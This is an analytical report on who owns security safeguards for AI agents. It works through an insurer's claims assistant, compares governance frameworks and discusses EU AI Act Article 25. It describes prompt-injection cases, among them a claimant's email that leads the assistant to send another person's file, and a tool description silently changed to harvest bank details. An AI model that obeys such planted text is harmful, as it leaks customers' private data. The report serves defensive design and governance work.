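| Insurer | AI customer and application provider | Customer | Application developer, system user and governance | Certificate holder, if it applies for one |
| Platform company | Orchestrated service provider | Provider | Agentic platform provider | Outside supplier |
| Model company | Model provider | Part of the provider's share | Model provider | Outside supplier |
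| Converter firm | No role | No role | No clear role | Outside supplier |

Microsoft wrote its model for itself and its customers, so the platform company takes Microsoft's place in the second column, as the seller of a product like Copilot Studio. The converter firm only converts the insurer's own documents into another form, though it might look like a data provider on the CoSAI map.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, does have a name for such a firm. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) defines "tooling and harness providers" as those whose tools developers and deployers can build into their agents. The brief puts the merchants and websites that an agent merely encounters in a separate category. The distinction is useful here because the handlers chose the converter but can't choose who emails them.

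### A planted instruction and a changed description

In the first fault, a claimant with a genuine claim for a burst pipe emails a receipt and includes an instruction to attach the file on another person's claim to the reply. The assistant looks up the second claim and sends the file, which gives the claimant a stranger's address, bank details and list of valuables.

The destination looks normal because the assistant's job includes replying to this claimant. A rule against sending mail to unknown addresses would not block the reply. The error is that the attached file belongs to someone else, so a safeguard needs a record of which file belongs to which claimant.

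Three of the four companies could have stopped this. The model company could have trained the model to resist such instructions. The platform company could have filtered the email or held the reply. The handlers could have limited which claims the assistant could open, but they gave it a single database account with access to every claim because that was the quickest to set up. The converter firm could not have stopped it, because the instruction was in the body of the email and never reached the converter.

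The second fault can occur without a hostile email. When the handlers approved the converter, the firm described it as a tool that turns a document into plain text. Some weeks later, the firm changes the description to ask for the claimant's name, policy number and bank details with each document. The platform fetches the new text automatically, and the assistant starts sending the details.

The firm may be stealing data, or it may just want to label its output better and not have thought about what an insurer is allowed to share. Either way, the insurer has lost control of the data.

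This time the model company can do little, because a model is supposed to follow a tool's description when it uses the tool. The platform company could have compared the new description with the approved one. The handlers could have restricted the converter to accept only the document as input, if the platform offers such a setting. The firm could have announced the change or not made it.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a paper from November 2025, separates the two dangers in a similar way. It covers attackers who plant instructions in otherwise legitimate data, attackers who distribute compromised servers, and agents that overstep their role unintentionally. The claimant belongs to the first group. The converter firm belongs to the second only if it acted on purpose, and an honest supplier that asks for too much doesn't quite fit any of the three groups.

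### Eight safeguards

| Safeguard | Effect on the planted instruction | Effect on the changed description |
|---|---|---|
| **Model resistance:** training the model to ignore commands in data | Makes success less likely | Little |
| **Input filter:** checking text before the model reads it | Catches some attempts | Helps only if it also checks descriptions |
| **Tool allow-list:** limiting the agent to named tools | Helps if the list leaves out the tool that sends mail | None, because the converter keeps its name |
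| **Description pinning:** refusing a description that differs from the approved one | None | Stops the new text before the model reads it |
| **Least privilege:** giving the agent only the access it needs | Keeps other people's files out of reach | Limits what the agent can pass on |
| **Approval before sending:** having a person check first | Works if the person looks at the attachment | Helps only if calls to the converter also need approval |
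| **Logging:** recording what the agent reads and sends | Shows whose file went out | Shows what the firm received, if the log includes inputs |
| **Notice of change:** a supplier's warning before it alters a tool | None | Gives the insurer time to object |

No single safeguard prevents both faults. Logging happens too late to prevent either, but without it the insurer might not know which customers to warn.

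Least privilege is probably the best defense against the first fault. Before the model reads an email, ordinary software can match the sender to a claim. The platform then gives the assistant a credential that opens only that claim, so the database refuses requests for any other, even if the model follows the planted instruction. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* explains that a request from a model is not an authorization decision, so the server or a gateway in front of it must enforce the permissions. The insurer runs its own database, so it can do much of this itself.

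Some claims need two files, for example when a leak in one flat damages the flat below and the same insurer covers both owners. The insurer would have to make exceptions for these claims, and a dishonest claimant could try to disguise a claim as one.

An allow-list is less useful if it only names tools, because the mail tool and the converter both belong on it. It would help the handlers more if the platform offered separate tools for drafting and sending replies. They could then allow only the drafting tool and send the replies themselves.

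### The owner of each safeguard

A cell in the next table names an owner only if the framework describes the safeguard specifically enough for a reader to know to put it in place. For example, a general duty to manage suppliers well doesn't count as notice of change. The AIUC-1 column follows the requirements of the January 2026 edition as reworded in LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. It assumes that the insurer applies for a certificate for its assistant; otherwise, the column would be empty.

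| Safeguard | AICM | Microsoft's model | CoSAI map | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model resistance | Several: the four provider roles | One: platform company | Several: model company, insurer | One: insurer |
| Input filter | Several: every role | One: platform company | Several: platform company, insurer, model's host | One: insurer |
| Tool allow-list | Several: mainly platform company, insurer | One: insurer | Several: platform company, insurer | One: insurer |
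| Description pinning | None | None | None | None |
| Least privilege | Several: every role | One: insurer | Several: platform company, insurer | One: insurer |
| Approval before sending | One: insurer | None | Several: platform company, insurer | None |
| Logging | Several: every role | None | Several: platform company, insurer | One: insurer |
| Notice of change | Several, through their contracts | None | None | None |

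All four frameworks assign at least one owner to model resistance, input filtering, the tool allow-list and least privilege. They agree most on the allow-list and least privilege, for which every framework makes the insurer an owner. They differ more on the input filter, which Microsoft's model assigns to the platform company alone and AIUC-1 assigns to the insurer alone.

The frameworks also differ on which safeguards need an owner. Three of the four assign an owner for logging, two for approval before sending, and only AICM for notice of change. None assigns one for description pinning, the most direct defence against the second fault.

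Of the 32 cells, 22 have at least one owner. The insurer is an owner in 20 of those, partly because it built the assistant and so is responsible as a developer as well as a customer. The converter firm appears in none of the cells.

### Cells that depend on the reading

The Microsoft column depends on whether a low-code platform counts as SaaS or PaaS. In its Copilot Studio FAQ, Microsoft calls the product "a fully managed SaaS offering" and says that it handles the infrastructure while "you build agents through a graphical interface". If the platform is classified as SaaS on that basis, the tool allow-list moves to the platform company. If it is classified as PaaS, the insurer becomes a second owner of the input filter.

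The table follows Microsoft's rule that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it. The platform company runs the loop and its filters, and the handlers choose the tools. Microsoft's June slides partly support making the insurer responsible for tools, since they list a harmful third-party app or plugin among the risks of the usage layer, which the customer owns whatever it buys. But the same slides put insecure MCP servers in the application layer, so a lawyer for the insurer could use them to argue the opposite.

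#### Model resistance and the input filter

The table has "several" under AICM because AIS-15, the control on separating instructions from data, applies to all four provider roles. There is a case for "one", since only the model company can train the model, but the other providers can at least label text correctly.

AIUC-1 requires outside testers to check whether the assistant resists prompt injection, and the insurer is responsible for the result. This is a reason not to enter "none" in the AIUC-1 cell, although "none" would also be reasonable because the insurer can't retrain the model.

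AICM's guidance on input validation, AIS-09, generally excludes customers. But its guidance on boundaries for agents, AIS-11, applies to all parties, and the Cloud Security Alliance lists "input/output validation" there among the protections each should implement. An insurer that saw itself purely as a customer could skip the filter under AIS-09 but would still need it under AIS-11. The table follows AIS-11 because the claims assistant is an agent.

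#### Approval and logging

AICM has one owner for approval, the application provider, because under the audit guidance for application providers, the auditor considers whether a user can confirm sensitive steps. This is weak support for the entry, since the control itself doesn't mention approval.

The CoSAI map is much stricter. It calls for user approval of any action that changes a user's data or acts on the user's behalf, and makes the agent platform, the application developer and the end user responsible. Taken literally, this would cover every reply the claims assistant sends. Checking 2,000 replies a day at thirty seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, or the full working day of two people. The insurer might decide this was still cheaper than writing the replies by hand. More likely, it would require approval only for replies with attachments, which would have covered the first fault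 but would not satisfy the map's wording.

The nearest AIUC-1 requirement, as LatticeFlow AI words it, is an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for timely human review. An alert sent a minute after the email could satisfy that, so the cell is "none". A stricter auditor might require review before the email is sent.

Microsoft recommends human approval elsewhere, but not in the shared responsibility model. The only phrase in the model that might cover logging is "device protections and monitoring", which Microsoft uses for the usage layer. If "monitoring" is read separately from "device", the insurer is responsible for it. It seems more natural to read the phrase as being about devices, and a company could monitor all its laptops without logging calls to the converter.

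Logging has a firmer basis in AICM. The Cloud Security Alliance includes it among the protections all parties should maintain around an agent, and tells providers to keep audit logs of API use and sandbox activity. The insurer still needs to find out whether the platform logs the full inputs to each call.

#### Description pinning and notice of change

Each framework has something close to description pinning. AICM's control on security testing, AIS-05, requires criteria for accepting "new information systems, upgrades and new versions". The new description could count as an upgrade, but someone would have to notice it before testing it. The Cloud Security Alliance also advises platform companies to record "configuration baselines and routing logic". A baseline that included tool descriptions would provide most of what pinning needs, but the advice is part of business continuity and is meant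 for restoring a failed service quickly. It doesn't require anyone to compare the baseline with a working service.

The CoSAI map has a similar control, which checks a running agent against a registered baseline but doesn't mention tool descriptions. In LatticeFlow AI's wording of AIUC-1, the company must test its system before deploying any change that requires formal review, and must name a person accountable for the change. Nobody at the insurer made this change, so nothing would start the review. AIUC-1's April edition moved towards approved interfaces and monitoring of third parties. A company applying for a certificate now should check whether the current text covers changed descriptions.

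The absence from Microsoft's model is more surprising because Microsoft has described software for the job. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* includes "schema drift detection", which compares the current schemas of tools (the formal definitions of their inputs) with a stored baseline and finds additions, removals and modifications. The feature should catch a new field for bank details, but it might miss a change in the plain-language description alone, depending on whether the software treats the description as part of the schema.

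A related post, Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, points out that the protocol has no layer that decides whether a particular tool call may run. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit adds one between the agent's side of the connection and the tool servers, where it can allow a call, deny it or require approval. So the technology for pinning and for checking calls exists, but nobody has the job of installing it. The insurer's handlers probably couldn't, because the platform company controls that connection. The platform company could, but none of the four frameworks requires it to.

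AICM assigns responsibility for notice of change through STA-11, which requires service agreements to cover change management. The insurer, the platform company and the model company must each include this in their contracts with suppliers. The converter firm, which would have to give the notice, is bound only if it signs such a contract.

AIUC-1 requires companies to vet vendors, but in LatticeFlow AI's wording the requirement applies to foundation and upstream model providers and covers data handling, security and compliance. The insurer would vet the model company, which is large and already under scrutiny, but could leave out the firm that receives every claimant's documents. Another requirement covers monitoring third parties' access to the AI system, but in the second fault the assistant sent the data out, and the converter firm never entered the insurer's systems.

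### Why several owners do not add up to independent protection

A second filter adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first, so a cell marked "several" doesn't guarantee that one company's filter will catch an attack that another's misses. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from tests of any product.

Suppose the platform company and the insurer each run a filter that misses 10% of planted instructions. The share that gets past both filters is the share the first misses, multiplied by the share of those missed instructions that the second also misses. For 1,000 attacks, the calculation is as follows.

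| How the errors overlap | Missed by the first filter | Of these, also missed by the second | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| The second misses half of what the first missed | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| The same errors | 100 | 100 | 10% |

A separate test of either filter would show a 90% success rate in all three rows, but ten times as many attacks get through in the last row as in the first. If the two filters made the same errors, the insurer would be paying for a second filter that stopped no additional attacks.

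The range of possible combined miss rates widens as more parties own a control. AICM applies input validation to four provider roles. Four filters that each missed 10% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their errors were independent, and 10% if they all missed the same attacks.

Two companies' filters are likely to miss some of the same attacks. The companies may buy the same filter, or train different filters on the same public collections of attacks. A polite request to attach a file looks like ordinary office mail to nearly any filter. Attackers increase the overlap by reusing wording that gets past one popular filter, since it may well get past others.

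If each company leaves the filter to the other, every attack gets through, yet the entry in the table is still "several".

Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. A database that opens only the claim being handled doesn't process the email's text, so clever wording has no effect on it. It fails for other reasons, such as a wrongly matched sender or a careless exception for claims that involve two files. If the filter missed 10% of attacks and the database rule failed in 10% of cases for unrelated reasons, about 1% of attacks would get past both. The causes may still be related, since the same busy handler could have misconfigured both.

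A second filter can also block more genuine email. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of the insurer's 2,000 daily emails, one filter holds up 20 genuine messages a day. Two filters hold up about 40 if their errors are independent, but still 20 if they make the same errors. The pair with independent errors gives better protection, but it also causes more complaints.

Under the requirements behind the table, nobody has to measure this overlap. The testing requirement in AIUC-1 comes closest, because testers attack the finished agent with its safeguards in place. This gives the combined failure rate, the figure the insurer most needs, but it doesn't show whether the second filter contributed anything or what would happen if the platform company replaced the first. Under AICM's AIS-05, the Cloud Security Alliance asks all parties to share test results promptly. But if two shared reports each give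 a 90% success rate without listing which attacks got through, they fit every row of the table above.

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggested classifying AI incidents by, among other things, their dependence on particular providers and the control that prevented or limited the loss. Over time, such records could show whether companies using the same filter suffer the same failures. They would show less about later safeguards, because when the first filter blocks an email, nobody learns whether the second would have blocked it too.

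The insurer could find out directly by sending the same few hundred test emails through both filters and recording each filter's result for every email, including those the other filter blocked. It would need the platform company's cooperation, because customers of a low-code platform usually can't see how the built-in filter classified a particular message.

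## How agents are assembled and whether the roles fit

Each part of the home insurer's claims assistant had one clear supplier, so the assistant was fairly easy to enter into the matrices. Surveys and security tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many real agents are harder to place. One company may hold several roles, or several companies may share a single role. An employee with no security duties may do the builder's work, and tools may appear or change after the agent goes into use.

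### What widely used agents have in common

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept those that could plan several steps, work with little supervision, make changes in other systems and handle loosely worded requests. The agents also had to be public, prominent, general in purpose and usable without programming. Twelve of the 30 were chat assistants, five worked mainly through a web browser, and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks, including Copilot Studio.

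The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and demonstrations, without testing how the agents behaved. They sent the entries to the developers, but only four gave substantive replies. The Index therefore records what companies disclose. An empty field means the researchers found nothing public, though the company may still have done the work.

Nearly all the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only the leading AI companies and the Chinese developers ran their own models. This concentration ought to help anyone filling in a matrix, because good evidence from three model providers would serve most buyers. But a faulty update from one provider could also affect many agents at once.

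The developers disclosed much less about the finished agents. Of 240 fields on safety, 135 were empty. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it, and the researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. The gaps were largest among the business platforms, where customers build their own agents and so have the most security work to do. On those platforms, 66% of the safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

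Twenty of the agents supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Staufer and colleagues concluded that every company they studied in detail had limited control over what happened between its agent and outside tools, even when it controlled nearly everything else.

The Index leaves out agents that companies keep for internal use and those made for a single field, such as law. It is also a year old, so the products and their documentation may have changed.

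### Who writes and runs the tools

Researchers' counts of MCP servers vary widely. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found 8,401 valid projects. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found more than twice as many, and *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) found well over 100,000.

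| Study | Where the researchers looked | Servers or projects | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* | Six marketplaces | 8,401 | Not counted here |
| Stein | GitHub and the Smithery registry | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Tang and colleagues | 17 marketplaces | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |

The counts used different methods, so the differences between them don't measure growth. Stein excluded servers with no GitHub stars and those without clearly described tools. Tang and colleagues searched far more marketplaces and included projects with no stars. Many servers in these counts may have few users, and the 2025 study classed more than half of its projects as low-value or abandoned.

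Individuals own most of the code. Tang and colleagues found that organisations owned about 19% of repositories with at least one tool that had no equivalent elsewhere, and about 15% of the rest. Some of the individual accounts may belong to employees publishing their company's work. The researchers found 18 tools from different servers for sending an email through Gmail, some by companies and some by individuals. One project had last been updated 15 days before they collected the data, and another 480 days before. A customer looking for an email tool could easily choose one that nobody maintains.

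Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, identified official servers published by registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google. These servers held about 5% of the tools but accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads, or 58%. Most downloads therefore came from companies that could sign a contract, even though most tools came from individuals. Download figures were available for only about a fifth of the servers, and they exclude tools that agents call over the internet without installing them.

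Whoever writes a tool may not be the one who runs it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) distinguishes between local and remote servers. A local server runs on the user's own machine with that user's permissions, while a remote server runs on a cloud platform. By May 2026, the security company Censys had detected more than 21,000 remote servers that anyone on the internet could reach. A customer can sandbox only the servers that run on its own machines.

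### One company with several roles

OpenAI trains the model inside ChatGPT Agent, writes the software that runs it and hosts the virtual computer the agent uses. In AICM's terms, OpenAI is at least a model provider, an orchestrated service provider and an application provider. But it is only the model provider for Breeze, a set of business agents from the software company HubSpot that runs solely on OpenAI's models.

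Holding several roles helps a company coordinate safety measures. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI can do this from the model to the finished product, while most makers of chat agents can't because they depend on someone else's model. If testers found that ChatGPT Agent followed instructions in planted emails, OpenAI could retrain the model, change the loop or require approval without persuading another company.

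The disadvantage is that AICM relies partly on companies checking one another, and two departments of OpenAI have no supplier contract between them. The Index offers mixed evidence on whether this leads to secrecy. Anthropic also makes both the model and the software in its Claude Code agent, which was the only product with public information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that trains its own models, had information in one of the eight. A company's willingness to publish seems to matter more than the number of roles it holds.

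### One role divided between companies

HubSpot's Breeze also has the opposite arrangement. A customer creates an agent by filling in parts of a prompt that HubSpot wrote. HubSpot's software selects the model, and the customer decides which events start the agent and whether its actions need approval. Approval is on by default when the customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

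Both companies therefore do the work of an application provider. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as "a joint product of the platform and the business user", which neither fully controls. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

Suppose such an agent follows an instruction in a stranger's message and changes a sales record. HubSpot's part of the prompt might have been too weak, or the customer might have added a sentence telling the agent to act on every request. Or each part could look reasonable alone but fail when combined. A matrix that assigns the prompt to "the application provider" would be correct but wouldn't show which company was at fault. The two companies would need to divide the prompt, with HubSpot responsible for the template, the customer for what it adds, and one of them for testing the two together.

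### A boundary inside one product

The model provider's role can also be divided, even within a product bought from one company. Pluto Security, a security company, built test agents in Copilot Studio and studied the records they left. It found that one user message could pass through three models. At the time, the defaults were Claude Sonnet 4.6 for orchestration, GPT-4.1 mini for a tool that runs a separate prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for operating a computer. Anthropic makes both Claude models, so these come from two model providers, although Pluto Security counts three. The person building the agent can choose a different model for each job.

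The testers sent hostile prompts to the prompt tool, and its model refused all five times. But the orchestrator did not treat the refusals as a warning. It kept planning with other tools and trusted their output.

The component did its job in all five refusals, but the rest of the system did not become more cautious as a result. In a well-run office, by contrast, a clerk who rejects a forged invoice tells the accounts team, which then checks anything else from that sender more carefully. OpenAI could have presented the five refusals as a perfect score. An audit of the component alone would have found no fault, because the fault lay in how the rest of the system handled its answers.

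Microsoft wrote the software that connects the models, so passing on the warning would be Microsoft's job under its own rule that responsibility follows the task. Under AICM, it would be the orchestrated service provider's job, and the advice to compare the outputs of models in a pipeline comes close to requiring it. The roles can therefore cover this failure if someone lists "act on another component's refusal" as a task, but none of the frameworks' controls on injected instructions does so in those words.

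Five refusals are a small sample, and Pluto Security doesn't report that the missing warning led to a successful theft. In some other tests, the platform reliably caught openly worded injected instructions and told the user about them. It also kept a detailed record of the orchestrator's decisions, which reached the customer's database about half an hour after a session ended.

### Employees who become builders

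In February 2026 Microsoft described ten common misconfigurations it had seen in companies' agents and gave advice on preventing them in Copilot Studio. They fall roughly into four groups.

| What went wrong | Misconfigurations |
|---|---|
| Too many people could use the agent | Sharing it with the whole organisation; not requiring users to sign in |
| The agent could do too much | Running with its builder's own permissions; sending email to recipients chosen by the model or outside the company; making risky direct web requests; using MCP tools that nobody reviews |
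| The set-up was unsafe | Writing passwords or keys into the agent; giving it no instructions |
| Nobody was looking after it | Leaving unused agents or connections in place; having no active owner |

Microsoft illustrates these risks with an imagined help desk agent. Someone on the support team builds it and uses an MCP tool to connect it to a company database, then turns off the sign-in requirement because they expect only colleagues to use the agent. This simple agent has more than half of the ten risks. Microsoft says that such agents are surprisingly common, though it doesn't say how many it found, and that security teams rarely receive any signal when someone creates one.

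The support worker is now doing an application provider's job. A matrix would correctly assign the work to the employer, but the person who can see the mistake and the person who can prevent it are in different departments. Administrators can limit sharing, block agents that don't require sign-in and restrict which tools builders may connect. The builder knows what the agent is for but may not know that these settings matter. AICM recommends dividing ownership among a company's own teams, and CoSAI separates governance from development, but neither helps if the support worker never tells anyone about the agent.

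Default settings therefore matter a great deal for such builders. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio's tools by default use the permissions of whoever is using the agent, and that builders see a warning if they substitute their own. But it also says that certain tools default to the builder's permissions. An employee who connected one of those tools and changed nothing could let every colleague read whatever the employee can read.

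A careful builder can also be unaware of part of the agent. Pluto Security found that when several employees share an agent, one of them can attach a subagent (a smaller agent the main one can call on) whose instructions the others can't read with their ordinary access. The main agent's owner might then be responsible for behaviour that only a colleague or an administrator could explain.

### Tools that arrive or change during use

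Microsoft's example of the invoice attack depended on the platform accepting a new tool description without anyone's approval. Pluto Security recorded this behaviour in Copilot Studio, which fetched the descriptions from an MCP server again at the start of every chat session. If the supplier had changed a description, the agent used the new text from the next session. Copilot Studio did not notify the builder, show a comparison with the old text or require new approval.

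Servers change often enough to make this a practical problem. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers, an average of 18 each. Many of these updates were probably harmless fixes, and some may not have changed the tools' descriptions. But a company that wanted a person to review every release would have many to read, especially if its agents used several servers.

Some research systems let the agent find new tools. Tang and colleagues mention MCP-Zero, which tests agents that retrieve tools on demand from a collection of 2,797. In their own experiment, they grouped candidate tools by function instead of putting them in one long list, and all four models completed more tasks, with gains of up to 12 percentage points on one measure. Better catalogues give developers a reason to offer agents more choice. But if an agent picks a converter from such a catalogue for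 an unfamiliar file, nobody has approved that converter for that file, even if the customer has approved the catalogue.

Most applications don't make up for this by requiring approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP tools. About 91% logged at least some activity and 77% let someone switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37% required approval before a tool ran. The researchers used a language model to classify most of the applications, and their sample excludes commercial products whose code isn't public.

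They also compare MCP with package managers, the programs that programmers normally use to install other people's code. A package manager provides a standard way to declare what an application depends on. MCP has no equivalent, so each application invents its own arrangements. This helps explain why the matrices don't list description pinning as a duty, because the people writing them couldn't point to a standard mechanism that everyone already used.

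### The argument over fixed roles

Critics of fixed roles can point out that many failures arise at the boundaries between parties, where each party's checks end. The ignored refusals in Copilot Studio are a small example. Staufer and colleagues warn more generally that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers, and that responsibility can spread along a chain of parties until nobody clearly bears it.

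Companies also can't see very far along the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses earlier research on the "accountability horizon", the point beyond a company's contractual partners where it has little view of who does what. A finance department may know that it buys from Microsoft and from a bank-detail service, but not who hosts that service or which model will handle a particular step. The paper also cites Widder and Nafus, who found in 2023 that guidelines on responsible AI often assume central control, even though an engineer in such a chain has only a limited role.

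A second objection is that a party may lack the means to perform its duty. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the organisations that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, although harm occurs in the settings they adapt it for. Their users understand the task best but may not know about weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found.

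Moving the duties to the model's developer would not solve this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that model providers can't fully foresee risks that appear only with a particular combination of tools and surroundings. For example, a developer can't know that a support worker will connect its model to a payroll database. But the article argues that some protections work best in the model, such as preventing it from reproducing sensitive training data, because otherwise every company downstream has to build its own. For injected instructions, these arguments support a division of responsibility like the one in CoSAI's chatbot example.

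*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording which party holds each layer of a system, and says that owning the deployed system doesn't by itself make a company responsible for layers it can't control. Under this principle, the help desk's employer would not be responsible for how OpenAI trained a model, but it could still be responsible for giving that model access to a database without requiring users to sign in.

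Defenders of roles have a good answer to part of this, because a role describes a function and not a company. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and allocates duties among them on principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. A company that performs two of these functions has two sets of duties. On this view, it is not a problem that OpenAI has several roles, and the help desk's employer became an integrator when its support worker connected the database.

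The confusion may even be a reason to have a matrix. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, warns that parties may deflect blame when responsibility is unclear. It recommends a matrix showing who owns tasks such as validation, approval for deployment, operation and incident response. These tasks are narrower than most of the roles in AICM, and HubSpot and its customer could go through them one at a time.

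This answer works best for companies with several roles and for employees who become builders, because in both cases the function has an owner once people recognise it. It works less well for Breeze, where two companies perform the same function and neither can see everything the other contributes. It doesn't help with a changed tool description if no role is responsible for noticing the change.

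Contracts are the usual remedy for such gaps. HubSpot's terms, for example, could specify who tests the completed prompt. The parties can adapt a contract to one agent, which they can't do with an industry-wide table. But each contract normally binds only the companies that sign it, so a promise from the bank-detail company may not bind its host. A small customer may also have to accept a large supplier's standard terms.

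Individuals write most tools, but companies' official servers get most of the downloads, so contracts could cover a large share of use while leaving out most suppliers. A company might reasonably limit its agents to tools from suppliers that will sign a contract, at least for sensitive data, and accept that its builders will have fewer tools to choose from.

### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes such contracts a legal duty for some systems. Under its fourth paragraph, which activeMind.legal reproduces, a third party that supplies "an AI system, tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this is meant to let providers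 who rely on other companies' parts meet their own obligations under the Act. It also says that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles, which is similar to what critics say of the industry matrices.

The article explicitly includes tool suppliers, whereas AICM has no role for them. It also places the duty on both sides, so a provider can cite the law if a supplier refuses to cooperate. If a company sold an agent that screens job applications, one of the Act's high-risk uses, and connected it to another firm's service for checking qualifications, the two would need an agreement. A good one would require notice before the supplier changed the tool's description and would let the provider test what the tool returns. But the paragraph mentions only information, access and assistance in general terms, so the parties would have to work out these details themselves.

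#### Scope and exceptions

Most of the agents discussed so far would probably fall outside the article, because the Act classifies systems by what they are for. Checking suppliers' invoices and summarising email are not in themselves high-risk uses, however much damage a hijacked agent could do. The danger from an injected instruction depends largely on what the agent can access.

In its summary, the European Commission's *Article 25* also notes an exception for suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. This is fair to a volunteer who publishes a connector and earns nothing from it, but it also removes the duty for many of the suppliers that a customer is least able to check. Tang and colleagues counted only servers whose code they could read, and many of these may qualify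 for the exception, though public code doesn't always carry an open-source licence.

According to the European Commission, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system it didn't build if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider is then free of its obligations for that system but must cooperate and supply necessary information. So if a personnel department turned a general office agent into one that ranks job applicants, its employer could take on a provider's legal duties. The support worker's position under AICM is similar, but no regulator enforces AICM.

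#### When it applies

Article 25 does not apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the sections on high-risk systems, including the one that contains this article. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

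- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date generally do not have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. Giving an agent a new model or tool could therefore bring it under the requirements, if that counts as a significant change.

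The amendment also moved machinery to a group of products that Article 25 doesn't apply to, and separate rules will cover AI in machines. For certain other products, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit the duties in Articles 17 to 25 because other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. This was a negotiating position, so a company should check the adopted text before relying on either provision.

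Even once the article applies, it will only govern dealings between a provider and its suppliers. Someone whose job application leaks through a faulty tool isn't a party to their agreement. *Law at the Speed of AI* points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability to manufacturers of defective components and software, meaning that an injured person doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. A tool supplier could therefore be liable for some kinds of harm even if no matrix gave it a role and no customer had asked it to sign anything.
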